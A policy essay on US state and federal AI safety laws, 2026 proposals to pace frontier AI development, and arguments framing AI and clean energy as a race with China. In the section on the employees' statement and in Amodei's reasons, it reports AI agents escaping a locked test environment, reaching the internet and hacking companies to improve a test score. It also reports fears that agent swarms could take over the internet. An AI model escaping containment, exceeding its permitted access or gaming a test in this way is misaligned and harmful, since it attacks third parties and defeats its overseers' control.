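New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to City & State (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and legislators won back part of what she had cut. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

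Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. She defended the act by saying, "The federal government doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Submitted to attorney general | Published and binding | Published and binding |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
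| Outside audits | Yearly | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing agencies | New office that can write rules |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

RAISE has one advantage over SB 53 that could matter in the long run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that RAISE sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience regulating cybersecurity. Large developers pay the office's running costs, and it can write new rules without going back to the legislature. If Patashnik is right about why reforms last, an office with its own income will help the law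 last more than a strongly worded preamble would.

### How opponents used China

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2025 the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said a patchwork of state laws would "slow American innovation and give China an opportunity to surge ahead". OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

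In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes how talk of a race leads lawmakers to make what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Once the aim is to outrun a rival, officials judge every rule by how much it slows development, and they assume that a month gained adds more to national security than any oversight could. They accept the dangers until the lead is safe, expecting that the winner can then write rules from a position of strength, an approach Abiri sums up as "win first, tidy up later". Lawmakers who might have compared several reasonable rules instead face a question of national survival, and leniency seems the only patriotic choice.

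Abiri thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold.

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than careless development takes away.

Against the first, he cites a popular ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure at the time. This is good evidence that leads shrink quickly, but weaker evidence that they disappear. Some of the tests he cites had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models, and in May 2026 Anthropic still put the American lead at several months.

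Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is mixed. He points out that China regulates too, and that its mandatory security review held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months, so American companies are wrong to think their Chinese competitors are unregulated. He also cites American drug approvals, where the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. But that shows a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, and the companies object to having a review at all. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank banking law, for example, cost American banks over $50 billion a year.

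On the third, Abiri argues that fast and careless development gives adversaries the same dangerous abilities a few months later. He starts with cyberattacks and disinformation, then moves to biological weapons and finally to systems that nobody controls, a sequence he takes from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the same testimony, Amodei said that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. Abiri counts this among the statements that encourage acceleration, so he uses a safety advocate's list of dangers to rebut an argument that the same advocate helped make.

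### The reply that safety is too cheap to matter

Advocates can also accept the race and dispute the price. The blogger Scott Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which takes the race "as a given". He considers laws like SB 53 and RAISE and estimates what they would cost a leading company:

- Two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A company might pay $25 million for the same work.
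- Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add about a thousandth at most.
- People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent.
- The advocates' next requests, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location, might add another 1 per cent.

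Alexander says the United States has ten times China's compute. If training costs 2 per cent more, an American company can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times. He also says the tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the extra 2 per cent shortens that lead by three to six days.

For comparison, Alexander cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips would cut the American advantage to about twofold. Some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including David Sacks, have favoured loosening the chip controls, and Alexander concludes that they are not really worried about the race. The criticism is fair, although Sacks would say that America wins the race by selling chips.

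The estimate is rough but persuasive for the laws it covers. Even if the true figure were 10 per cent, the delay would be two to four weeks. The figure depends on the size of the company. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25 per cent to the cost of a $100 million one, which is a good reason for both states to put most of the burden on the largest developers.

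The same reasoning causes trouble when it is applied to measures that take time. The 30-day federal review that Trump approved in June 2026 costs very little money, but if it held up a company's work for the full period, it would use up at least five times as much of the lead as Alexander's whole 2 per cent. A six-month pause would take a quarter to a half of a lead of one to two years. Anyone who has defended safety rules because they hardly affect the race has accepted that effect as the test, and pacing measures fail it because they are meant to slow development.

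Alexander thinks that if advocates one day win rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, just as China solves its chip shortage, China will be "a relevant response to concerns about safety". An opponent of slowing AI could quote that sentence. Alexander's defence is that most people who want a pause want China to pause as well, so the United States would lose none of its lead. That argument supports a treaty, but it doesn't support one country slowing down alone.

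An advocate can use Alexander's numbers more carefully by saying, "Even if you believe in the race, this law delays you by a week," without endorsing the race. Alexander starts out this way but later writes that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China". The careful version leaves room to argue later that a much lower risk of catastrophe is worth a smaller lead. That argument will be awkward to make after years of promising that safety barely reduces the lead.

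So far the reply hasn't stopped advocates from asking for more. By July 2026, a bipartisan federal bill included outside audits, which Alexander had listed as a future demand. But audits also cost little by his estimate, so this example doesn't test the worry about costlier rules.

His reply also narrows the case for safety rules, because it favors rules against catastrophe at the expense of rules against bias. His example of a rule that could really hurt the US is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to check whether their AI systems discriminated. He argues that China hopes to win by using AI everywhere, and that Colorado's law would slow that kind of adoption in the US.

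Rejecting the race premise, as Abiri does, avoids these problems. If no lead lasts, a month of delay loses little that the country could have kept, and an advocate can defend expensive measures on their merits. But listeners first have to give up a belief that most of Washington holds, which is a lot to ask for a reporting requirement. The text of SB 53 uses neither reply, so it neither supports nor disputes the race premise.

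### The attempts at preemption

Their opponents took that premise to Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Republican-controlled Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1 despite those warnings, so there are limits to what invoking China can achieve in Washington.

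President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument, made at each step, that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

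The pressure has had some effect anyway. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The new version relies mainly on notices to the public, and the privacy group says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The argument in Congress has moved on to what companies should accept in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden those laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have put existing federal programmes into law. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft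 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Risk transparency and incident reports are the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE, and the ban on new audit duties would stop California and New York from restoring the audits they dropped. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force.

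As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

The preemption proposal that most angered safety advocates came from Anthropic, which many of them had regarded as an ally. On October 16, 2026, Politico published the confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would override SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

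Under the leaked draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of damage at about the level in California's definition of catastrophe. The court would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it doesn't direct the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

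Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the outside evaluators would not need a licence and that the department could never set standards for them. With state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

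Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put the company's published proposals into bill text for offices that had asked for it, and left out things Anthropic would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

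Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already restricted its models, which would explain why the draft bill makes blocking a model so difficult. A company that wants one set of rules and fears arbitrary officials could want such a bill without thinking about China at all. The reports on the draft don't support the claim that Anthropic came to favor preemption through its own arguments about China, which would have helped the case against competition framing.

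### Weak laws that have lasted

Unlike the federal testing arrangements, which were meant to be voluntary, SB 53 and RAISE are compulsory. Both laws name loss of control as a risk, and repealing them takes a legislative vote. The Biden administration's diffusion framework, which officials justified by competition with China, lasted four months. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the federal government has been hostile throughout. RAISE has not yet taken effect. Neither law has been through a change of governor, but SB 53 will face one when Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

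Much of this durability comes from the laws' form rather than from the arguments for them. Arguing from public safety also did not save the most demanding measures. The final laws omit the shutdown requirement, the audits, the duties before training and the ban on unreasonably risky models, and the largest fines fell from billions of dollars to a few million. Companies may also have tolerated the final laws because they require little more than the best developers were already doing.

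The sponsors of these laws did little to entrench or weaken the premise that AI is a race, and their opponents used it against them from the first bill to the moratorium. The laws were narrowed severely even though their sponsors did not argue from competition, so competition framing cannot explain all the narrowing elsewhere. Defenders of that framing can add that these are modest laws from two friendly states and that Congress may yet override them, but for now the laws impose binding safety duties on frontier model developers.

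## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began asking for limits on how fast companies may develop AI, which neither California nor New York imposes. Some of them had spent years warning about a Chinese lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the most prominent. He called for slower progress, and several of his main rivals agreed. This is evidence against the idea that arguing from competition traps safety advocates, which would have made it hard for him to call for a slowdown or be taken seriously when he did. But he still believed in the race with China, and this limited how much slowing he could ask for.

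### The employees' statement

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, paused the company's training runs. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

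A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

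The statement doesn't mention China. The signatories wrote that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, presenting the race as an obstacle to remove rather than something to win. The statement makes more sense if the signatories think they are in a trust dilemma, where they mainly need reassurance about each other, than in the prisoner's dilemma Axios described. Tools for checking what others are doing might be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a true prisoner's dilemma someone would also have to punish cheating.

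OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that "at some point in the future" AI may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

Amodei signed as well, though much of his other writing that summer was about staying ahead of authoritarian governments. In a June essay he again called for a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Shortly before the employees' statement appeared, he warned that such governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US" (Willison, 2026).

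The June essay also explains why advocates had concentrated on measures like export controls and transparency laws. Amodei wrote that these were not enough, "but they have felt like all that was possible." By his account, then, export controls were partly a substitute for stronger measures that seemed out of reach.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached tens of millions of people. Four days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

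Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

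Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law.
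3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers could learn a great deal from current models, he argued, and an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

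Critics of the argument for using a lead to buy time had said that waiting for more capable models is always an excuse to wait a little longer. In September 2026, one of the argument's best-known defenders said that the time had come, so his belief in a race had not stopped him from recognising a moment to slow down.

### How far a lead can stretch

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. He argued that even if those projects controlled their AI, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example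 with AI-driven drones.

This limit is tight because, however gently American companies slow down, they gain no more time than the lead they started with. Suppose they are six months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their normal speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. After 18 months, the Americans have made 12 months of progress and the Chinese have made 18, so the lead is gone. The Americans have reached that point six months later than they would have at full speed. At half speed, the lead would have lasted only 12 months, and they would still have gained six months.

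Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but in May Anthropic estimated the American lead over China at "at least several months". On his own premises, the United States could not safely take all the time he wanted unless its lead grew or China slowed down too. That conclusion is somewhat too strict, because Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, so a slowdown by American companies would probably slow them as well. Companies can also make better use of the time they have, which is why Amodei put so much emphasis on alignment research.

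Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and trained engineers, and a small lead on a benchmark does not give a country the capacity to build drones. Like Katzke and Futerman, he warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke Beijing to act first, perhaps against Taiwan.

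Bauschard's sharpest charge is that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control when he discusses safety, but treating it as an obedient instrument of the state when he discusses China. This is only partly fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both possibilities, and someone can reasonably fear both that a Chinese system will disobey Beijing and that it will obey. The criticism is more damaging when applied to the United States, because if nobody yet knows how to control such systems, it isn't clear that an American lead would put America in control.

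### Trump's refusal

By the evening of September 12, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed with Amodei, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Musk's support was notable because in May he had been among those who raised concerns about a voluntary testing order with President Trump. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who thinks the risks are overblown, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

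Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump told reporters during a trip to Ireland that the United States was leading China and that "frankly I want to keep it that way". Supporters of the lead argument had hoped that a government with a lead would feel secure enough to use some of it for safety, but Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

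However, he also denied that there was any danger. He called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call that Huang took during a conference, and said robots were not going to take over the world. A president who believes this would probably refuse to slow AI down even if China had no AI industry. Race arguments gave him a patriotic way to refuse, but it is much harder to show that they caused the refusal.

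*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, argued more directly from competition with China. It said that Americans were invested in winning a "technological arms race with China" and that Amodei's call for cooperation with Beijing would mean "ceding the American edge". It compared him to Robert Oppenheimer, a "crybaby scientist" in President Truman's words, who led the building of the atomic bomb and then wanted atomic energy under international control.

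Amodei had tried to prevent this reading. He had written that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead, and he supported export controls at least as strongly as most Republicans did. The editors read him this way anyway. But neither they nor Trump, in the remarks Garekar reports, quoted his earlier warnings about China against him. Both were repeating a belief already common in Washington.

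Those warnings may have made the proposal more credible to officials. Citing Bessent gave Amodei some common ground with a senior member of the cabinet, and he would have been easier to dismiss if he had sounded indifferent to Beijing. But the first official reaction was hostile. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thought the week's debate was as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about the technology.

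### Distrust of the companies

David Sacks, by then chairman of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies they could slow down whenever they liked: "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and of seeking regulation that would leave newer rivals behind. He added that slowing down was in their own interest, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous product-liability claims.

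Trump suspected something different, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules seem unlikely to both entrench the leading companies and ruin them.

Sacks is right that a worried company can act alone, and Amodei's first step was to do so. But a company that slows down by itself may lose its place to a less careful one. The July signatories asked for a way around that problem. Liability isn't much of a substitute, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, is gloomier. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely whatever its leaders say.

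Critics of the industry were suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf wrote that Amodei was very worried but not worried enough to delay the share sale.

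Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank, but an evaluator whom a company invites in has no such power. This is a better objection than the one about motives because it would apply even if Amodei's motives were entirely good.

### A hotline with China

Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official accounts side by side. The accounts are nearly identical, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence".

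Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from both countries talked in New York shortly before the summit about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Press reports earlier in 2026 had also mentioned possible talks. The idea therefore predates Amodei's essay, though the essay and the alarm around it may have made the channel easier to announce. Trump agreed to the channel within two weeks of calling fears about AI a hoax.

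Parekh summed up both governments' reaction to Amodei's call on its first weekend as "Washington and Beijing pass." China's later official response to the summit was cautious but positive. *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, announced the dialogue and the channel without mentioning a slowdown. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, and contrasts his measured tone with Trump's dismissals. This is some evidence that Beijing has an interest in AI safety, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits.

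A channel for incidents is also far from pacing, because it lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong but doesn't require either to build more slowly. It could still help with a problem raised that month by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), who argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that frightening Americans was not enough and that China had to become properly scared of AI too. Official reports of real accidents might be the compelling evidence that Amodei thought hostile powers would need.

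Pairing talks with export controls, as Amodei did, may make the larger agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials would hear that the United States will slow down only as far as it can while staying ahead, and that it will keep trying to limit their chips in the meantime. Such an offer would make China safer but guarantee that it stays behind. Amodei would answer that the controls allow the United States to slow down without losing its lead, which could be true even if they also make an agreement harder to reach.

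### The White House accord

Four days after the summit, Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

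The signatories agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary, though it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump.

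Within three weeks, the first of Amodei's steps had become a voluntary industry promise, and part of the third had become a hotline. Nothing came of the second, limits on how fast democratic countries' own companies advance. As critics of competition framing predict, officials left out the only measure that would have slowed anyone. This evidence is not conclusive, because limits on speed were also the most expensive step and raised antitrust problems, so they might have failed even without a rival.

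### The November outline

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation. He praised the hotline and the accord, and then asked for the legal force that neither had:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even a training run or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
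3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model must wait before anyone uses it to improve future frontier models. The wait would begin at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. The government must pace the frontier itself, making further advances in capability depend on matching progress in safety and security.

These proposals address Karpf's complaint about bank supervisors fairly well, since a regulator could now back its demands with penalties. They also go further than the bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress that autumn. Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

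Amodei again ruled out stopping, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. The first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wanted the United States to pursue safety talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

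In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his reply to people who say that safety rules will hand China the lead: the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that worry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three export-control bills to restrain China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

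This is a change from early 2025, when he wanted the country to build a margin before regulating. By November 2026 he thought the margin was big enough to begin. The person most closely associated with the lead argument was now using it to ask for rules that would slow American companies. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made in September.

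### Pacing within the lead, or pausing to get a deal

Some safety advocates thought Amodei had asked for far too little, and China was central to their disagreement with him. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He supports mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and likes the idea of a waiting period. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. A domestic slowdown therefore cannot be enough, and a deal with China is probably necessary.

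The project's model gives a rough idea of what the waiting period would achieve. If the United States adopted it in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement in a model, the median results would be these:

| Measure | Delay to AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
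| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second row is included because Anthropic had promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland says the numbers are very uncertain, and the estimates assume a generous version of the rule. Still, delays of this size would roughly fit inside a lead of several months, unlike a delay of many years. A proposal that respects Amodei's limit is therefore likely to look like the November outline.

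Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He would also try to slow China down.

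Lifland partly accepts the race premise, since his fallback plan, like Amodei's, depends on staying ahead of China. They differ mainly about which side should take the first risk and what Beijing would conclude from an American pause. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, a visible pause could persuade China to hold back too. If China would rather win than share restraint, the pause would waste part of the American lead, though a short one need not waste all of it. The hotline and Xi's remark about human control are slight evidence of a trust dilemma, because China gave up almost nothing for either.

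Mowshowitz, who also agrees with much of the November essay, doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so it can race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. This objection concerns rivalry between American companies, so it would apply even without competition from China.

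The 2026 debate shows that an advocate who has argued from competition can later call for slowing down. But Amodei still accepted the premise of a race, and opponents easily used it against him. The premise also limited his request to a slowdown short enough to preserve the lead over China, and the size of that lead was uncertain. The federal government accepted only the voluntary and diplomatic parts of the proposals. Defenders can say that his record on China made his call harder to dismiss and that the hotline is a real gain. However, none of the limits on speed has become law, and neither the hotline nor the accord has yet been tested by a new president or a dispute with Beijing.

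## Clean energy argued as a race with China

The AI proposals of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know which will last, but American climate advocates have described clean energy as a race with China since about 2009, through three changes of party in the White House. Climate advocates had an easier task than AI safety advocates, because they mostly wanted their country to build more of something.

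### The climate bill of 2009

On June 26, 2009, the House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act by 219 votes to 212, as Physics Today reported. Its main part was a cap-and-trade system, in which the government would limit carbon emissions, lower the limit over several decades, and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans, and many supporters hoped that talking about China would help win those votes.

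*Will America lose the clean-energy race?* (Norris and Jenkins, 2009) compared the contest to the race to the Moon and warned that the new industry might end up "headquartered in China". The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that America would either price carbon and regulate well or "gradually cede this industry to Beijing". A US Senate (2013) paper later quoted that passage to dispute it. Environmental groups also made the argument. NRDC's president, Frances Beinecke, wrote in *If the Green Economy Is Coming, America Must Start Leading Now* that the bill "isn't just about saving the planet" but also about keeping America's economic leadership.

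*Can the U.S. Compete with China?* (Stein, 2010) quotes the most careful version of this argument, made by Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund. He argued that China could direct money into clean energy by central planning, while the United States could match it only with private investment, which would come only if polluting cost money. A limit on carbon was therefore the way to "win the race". Krupp was presenting the part of the bill that most burdened American companies as the part that would make them competitive.

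President Obama made the argument to people who did not believe in climate change. In *The 2010 State of the Union Address*, Obama (2010) said that China was not waiting and added, "I do not accept second place for the United States of America." He argued that clean-energy incentives were right "even if you doubt the evidence" on climate change, because the country that led in clean energy would lead the world economy. A senator could accept that argument and vote for the bill without accepting climate science. But a senator who accepted only that argument had no reason to support a carbon limit if a cheaper way of helping American manufacturers turned up.

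The argument persuaded at least one important Republican, Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. He said he had once worried that an emissions deal would help Chinese competitors. In remarks that Grist reproduced, he said every day without a carbon price was now "a day that China uses to dominate the green economy". Legal Planet's *A Rare Example of Bipatisanship* (2009) summarises a plan he had already set out with the Democrat John Kerry, which combined climate action with nuclear power and a warning about Chinese dominance of renewables. In February 2010 Graham (2010) told a business audience, "It is not about polar bears to me, it's about jobs." In the same speech he refused to back a "half-assed" energy bill that left out the carbon price. Competition framing therefore does not always push people towards the easy measures, since Graham used it to defend the hardest measure, a carbon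 price.

In April he quit the negotiations during a quarrel over Democratic plans to take up immigration, a departure Schweiger lamented in *Time to Finish the Job*. In July Obama warned that failure could help cement China's position as the leader in clean energy, according to the Colorado Independent. The Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill that month, and no Republican senator supported any version of it.

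In the fullest post-mortem of the bill, *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames a strategy of bargaining among business leaders, large environmental groups and members of Congress, with no broad movement behind it, while the Republican Party was moving sharply to the right. In E&E News' *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves*, Edward Markey, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the health-care fight. Neither explanation has much to do with China. The race argument probably didn't sink the bill, but it didn't overcome party pressure either.

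Skocpol also writes that consultants told the advocates to talk about green jobs, public health and foreign oil, "anything but the threat of global warming". One environmental leader complained to her, "I can’t work on a problem if I cannot name it."

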